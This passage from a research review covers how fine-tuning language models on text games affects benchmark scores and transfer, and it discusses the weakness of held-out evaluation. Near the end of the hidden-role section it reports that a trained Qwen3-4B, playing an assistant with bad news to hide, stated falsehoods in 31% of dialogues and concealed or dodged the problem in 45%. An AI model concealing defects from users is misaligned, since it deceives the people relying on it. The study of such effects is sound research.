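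where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls as the better continuation becomes more likely relative to the worse one. One version used about 10,000 pairs of whole dialogues, and another used about 86,000 pairs of single turns.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model plays the games itself. The method here, GRPO, has it play each instance eight times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its moves become more or less likely according to

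$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

In Taboo, a win on try $n$ gets a reward of $1/n$, and a loss or an abort gets 0. Suppose the model wins twice on the first try, twice on the second, and fails four times. The mean reward is 0.375, so the first-try wins get $A = 1.5$, the second-try wins 0.3 and the failures −0.9. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This may be why Llama, which completed no episode of Wordle with a clue before this training, still completed none afterwards.

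### What Llama learned

Horst and colleagues tested each version on new instances of the seven trained games, on seven unseen games such as Codenames and a text adventure, and on standard benchmarks. The benchmarks included IFEval, a test of instruction following, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Training | Clemscore, trained games | Clemscore, unseen games | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
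|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 76.9 | 43.4 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 67.3 | 13.2 |
| Imitation, then preferences between dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 68.4 | 9.3 |
| Imitation, then preferences between turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 70.8 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 33.9 | 76.7 | 43.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 31.8 | 75.8 | 41.6 |

Imitation training doubled the model's score on the trained games but did not improve its score on unseen ones. The two-point drop on unseen games means little, since Horst and colleagues saw some scores change by up to five points with the type of graphics processor. The model's IFEval score also fell by almost ten points, and its MMLU-Pro score fell to about what guessing among ten options would give. The MMLU-Pro result probably has more to do with how the model answered than with lost knowledge, because its score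 on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 40 to 47.

Reinforcement learning produced the opposite pattern. Scores improved more on unseen games than on trained ones and hardly changed on the benchmarks. Horst and colleagues conclude that only this method taught something general, but the results for individual games make that conclusion less certain.

Average quality on the trained games rose by ten points, more than eight of which came from Wordle with a critic. Quality in that game rose from 50 to 100 while the percentage of episodes played to completion fell from 6.67 to 3.33, which is consistent with two completed episodes out of 30 before training and one afterwards. If quality in that game had stayed at 50, the clemscore after reinforcement learning would have been about 20, almost the same as without training.

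The gain on unseen games is based on more episodes but is also uneven. In a version of the map game where the player must write out the map as structured text, the percentage played rose from 20 to 78. Across the other six games it rose by less than one point on average, though quality improved by 11 points in the text adventure and 15 in Codenames. These changes imply a clemscore of about 31 on unseen games, slightly below the published 33.9. Horst and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer episodes reaching the turn limit. Finishing a game is a useful general skill, but most of these games are supposed to measure something else.

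Imitation also improved play in some games far more than in others. Quality rose from 23 to 97 in private/shared and from 55 to 94 in drawing, but only from 32 to 37.5 in Taboo. So an 8-billion-parameter model could learn from 214 example games to report almost perfectly what its partner had been told. This fits the view that private/shared tests record-keeping more than insight into another mind. Describing and guessing words was apparently much harder to learn from examples.

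The private/shared skill was also easy to lose. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, quality in that game fell from 97 to 21. The reward counted only the details the model gave its partner, not the questions about what the partner knew.

Whether imitation helps beyond the trained games may depend on model size. Imitation raised Llama-3.1-70B's clemscore from 37.2 to 53.6 on trained games and from 47.4 to 54.4 on unseen ones, but its IFEval score still fell by six points. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning on the larger model.

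### Which games help with which

Momentè and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on one role each, such as the Taboo guesser, and tested every copy on 15 roles from nine games. Training on spatial games helped with other games, including some word games, more often than training on word games did.

Shared skills alone don't easily explain several of the results. Learning to dictate grids in the drawing game raised the model's quality score as describer in the reference game by 20 points, but learning to describe in the reference game lowered its score for dictating grids by 13. In Taboo, practice at describing made the model worse at guessing, and vice versa, by about 13 points each. If both roles mainly tested word knowledge, practice at one should not have hurt the other. However, each role had only 20 test instances, so the 20-point change in the reference game amounts to four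 episodes.

The LM Playschool Challenge offers a broader test because its teams could train however they liked. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* gives official results showing that eight of the 11 entries beat their starting model on hidden instances of familiar games, but only four did so on unfamiliar kinds of games. All four started from Qwen3.5-2B, which scored only 3.7 on the unfamiliar games, so its score had little room to fall. The seven entries based on larger models all scored lower on those games than their starting models.

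Even the gains on unfamiliar games could come mostly from games that resemble the training games. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* concentrated on Wordle in the later stages of training, and three new variants of Wordle accounted for 82.5% of its gains on unfamiliar games. The trained model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 68.5 to 51.9.

### Training on hidden-role games

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports clearer signs of transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the hidden-role games Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and held back Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing. In Chameleon, everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon has to blend in.

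The model first imitated winning players' turns from 292 games. It then learned from wins and losses through reinforcement learning, playing one seat on a team with frozen copies of itself against Google's much stronger Gemma-3-27B. For comparison, He and colleagues gave the untrained model strategy notes that GPT-5 had written from records of its games. The table shows how often each version beat Gemma when it controlled a whole team.

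| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| No training, with strategy notes | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| The same run, 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten lighter runs, 240 updates (average) | 75.0% | 45.8% |

The strategy notes added about six points across all six games. Imitation helped only with the trained games, as it had with the smaller Llama. Reinforcement learning then raised the win rate on the held-out games to 54.4%, nearly 16 points above the untrained model.

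That figure is an optimistic estimate of the transfer. He and colleagues report the best point of one run, which they chose by its results on the held-out games. At the same point in a second run, the model was no better at these games than before any training. The ten lighter runs are more informative because their results were not selected in this way. All ten finished with higher scores than the imitation stage, by six points on average, so some transfer is real.

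It is less clear whether the skill extends beyond hidden-role games. The held-out games are also hidden-role games, so they share accusations, votes and secret teams with the training games. In a wider tournament of 17 social games, the trained models improved mainly in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining. Their results in bluffing and other strategy games did not change significantly. These results are evidence of a skill shared across hidden-role games, but not of general social intelligence.

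Part of that skill was voting together. In the held-out games, 64% of the majority side's votes went to a hidden player after reinforcement learning, up from 47% after imitation. The method was sometimes crude. In one game of Werewolf, the seer announced that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", and her three teammates, including Shirley herself, repeated the accusation word for word. The villagers still voted out a werewolf. Repeating a teammate's accusation works well when every teammate is a copy of the same model, but human teammates might find it suspicious.

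The majority side's improvement carried over to a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, against which its win rate rose from 41% after imitation to 57%. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent, so the model had probably learned how to fool Gemma in particular. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also reports that success on the good side carries over. Its trained model won 72% to 96% of its games on that side, depending on which model played the wolves.

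The training also changed how the model behaved outside the games. In a test by He and colleagues, the model played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product. After 240 updates, it stated outright falsehoods in 31% of the dialogues, down from 47% after imitation training, but it concealed the problem or dodged the question in 45%, up from 27%. Its overall truthfulness did not change significantly.

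### Self-play and human partners

In self-play training, a model learns by playing games with copies of itself. When two players have strictly opposed interests, this can in theory be guaranteed to lead to optimal play, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Games that reward cooperation have no such guarantee, and two copies might develop habits that only they understand.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a set of items with private values, as in Game Arena's Bargaining. They talk, then submit separate proposals, and both get zero if the proposals don't match. If the first player's items are worth $X$ to that player and the second player's are worth $Y$ to the other, the first player's reward is

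$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the players share one goal, with $\lambda = 0$ each cares only about its own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself and learned from the dialogues with above-average rewards. Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds and paid people to play with the resulting models.

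| Goal | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With a person, before | With a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own items ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared total ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The improvement clearly carried over to people. (The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and declined before the tenth round.) But the model had mostly learned to reach a deal at all. When each player cared about its own items, the share of self-play games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. The average score per deal was roughly the same before and after:

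$$\frac{0.4}{0.068} \approx 5.9, \qquad \frac{5.8}{0.964} \approx 6.0.$$

With human partners in the same version, later models did no better than earlier ones when Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal. They conclude that the model got better at following the rules and stopped inventing items, but did not learn to negotiate well. Even after training, only 49% of these games with people ended in a deal that neither player could have improved on without leaving the other worse off.

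Training went worst in strict competition, the case with the most support in theory. The model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. The rules may partly explain this. Whenever a deal gives one player a positive reward, the other gets a negative one and would do better to refuse and take zero. Good players would therefore rarely agree, leaving few successful deals to learn from.

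### What a score means after training

Training can make a small model better than much stronger ones at the games it has practised. After training, Qwen3-1.7B beat Gemma in 81% of He and colleagues' trained games, compared with 64% for GPT-5-mini. On the held-out games, Qwen3-1.7B won 37% and GPT-5-mini won 56%. Results on the trained games alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two models for most other purposes.

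In a similar case from the LM Playschool results, one team raised Qwen3.5-2B's public clemscore to 49.6, well above the 31.9 of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model. On unfamiliar kinds of games, the team's model scored 14.6, below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's 18.0. The public score still accurately measured how well the model played the public games, but it had become a poor predictor of how well it played other kinds.

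Such training takes few resources. Horst and colleagues doubled Llama's score on the trained games with public transcripts and a single graphics processor. Developers also have a good reason to do it even if they don't care about leaderboards, because the automatic scoring that makes these games convenient tests also provides the feedback that reinforcement learning needs.

Designers can respond by holding games back, as LM Playschool did with its closed episodes. It also measured each entry's improvement over its starting model. New games are easy to write, and programs can compose them. The competition shows that the held-back games must be of unfamiliar kinds, because hidden instances of familiar games did little to expose narrow training. The best public entry, based on the 9-billion-parameter model, scored higher on those hidden instances (59.2) than on the public games (53.4). On unfamiliar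 kinds of games, it scored 22.1, below its starting model's 24.9.

Holding games back has practical limits. Testers can compare a trained model with its starting model only if they have access to the starting model, which outsiders usually don't for commercial models. Held-out games also lose their value once developers use them to choose between versions of a model, as was done by He and colleagues, who suggest using a third set of games for that. While a game stays secret, outsiders can't check its prompts and scoring for mistakes. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* links to an online copy of the competition's closed set, so others can now inspect those games, but the next competition will need new ones.
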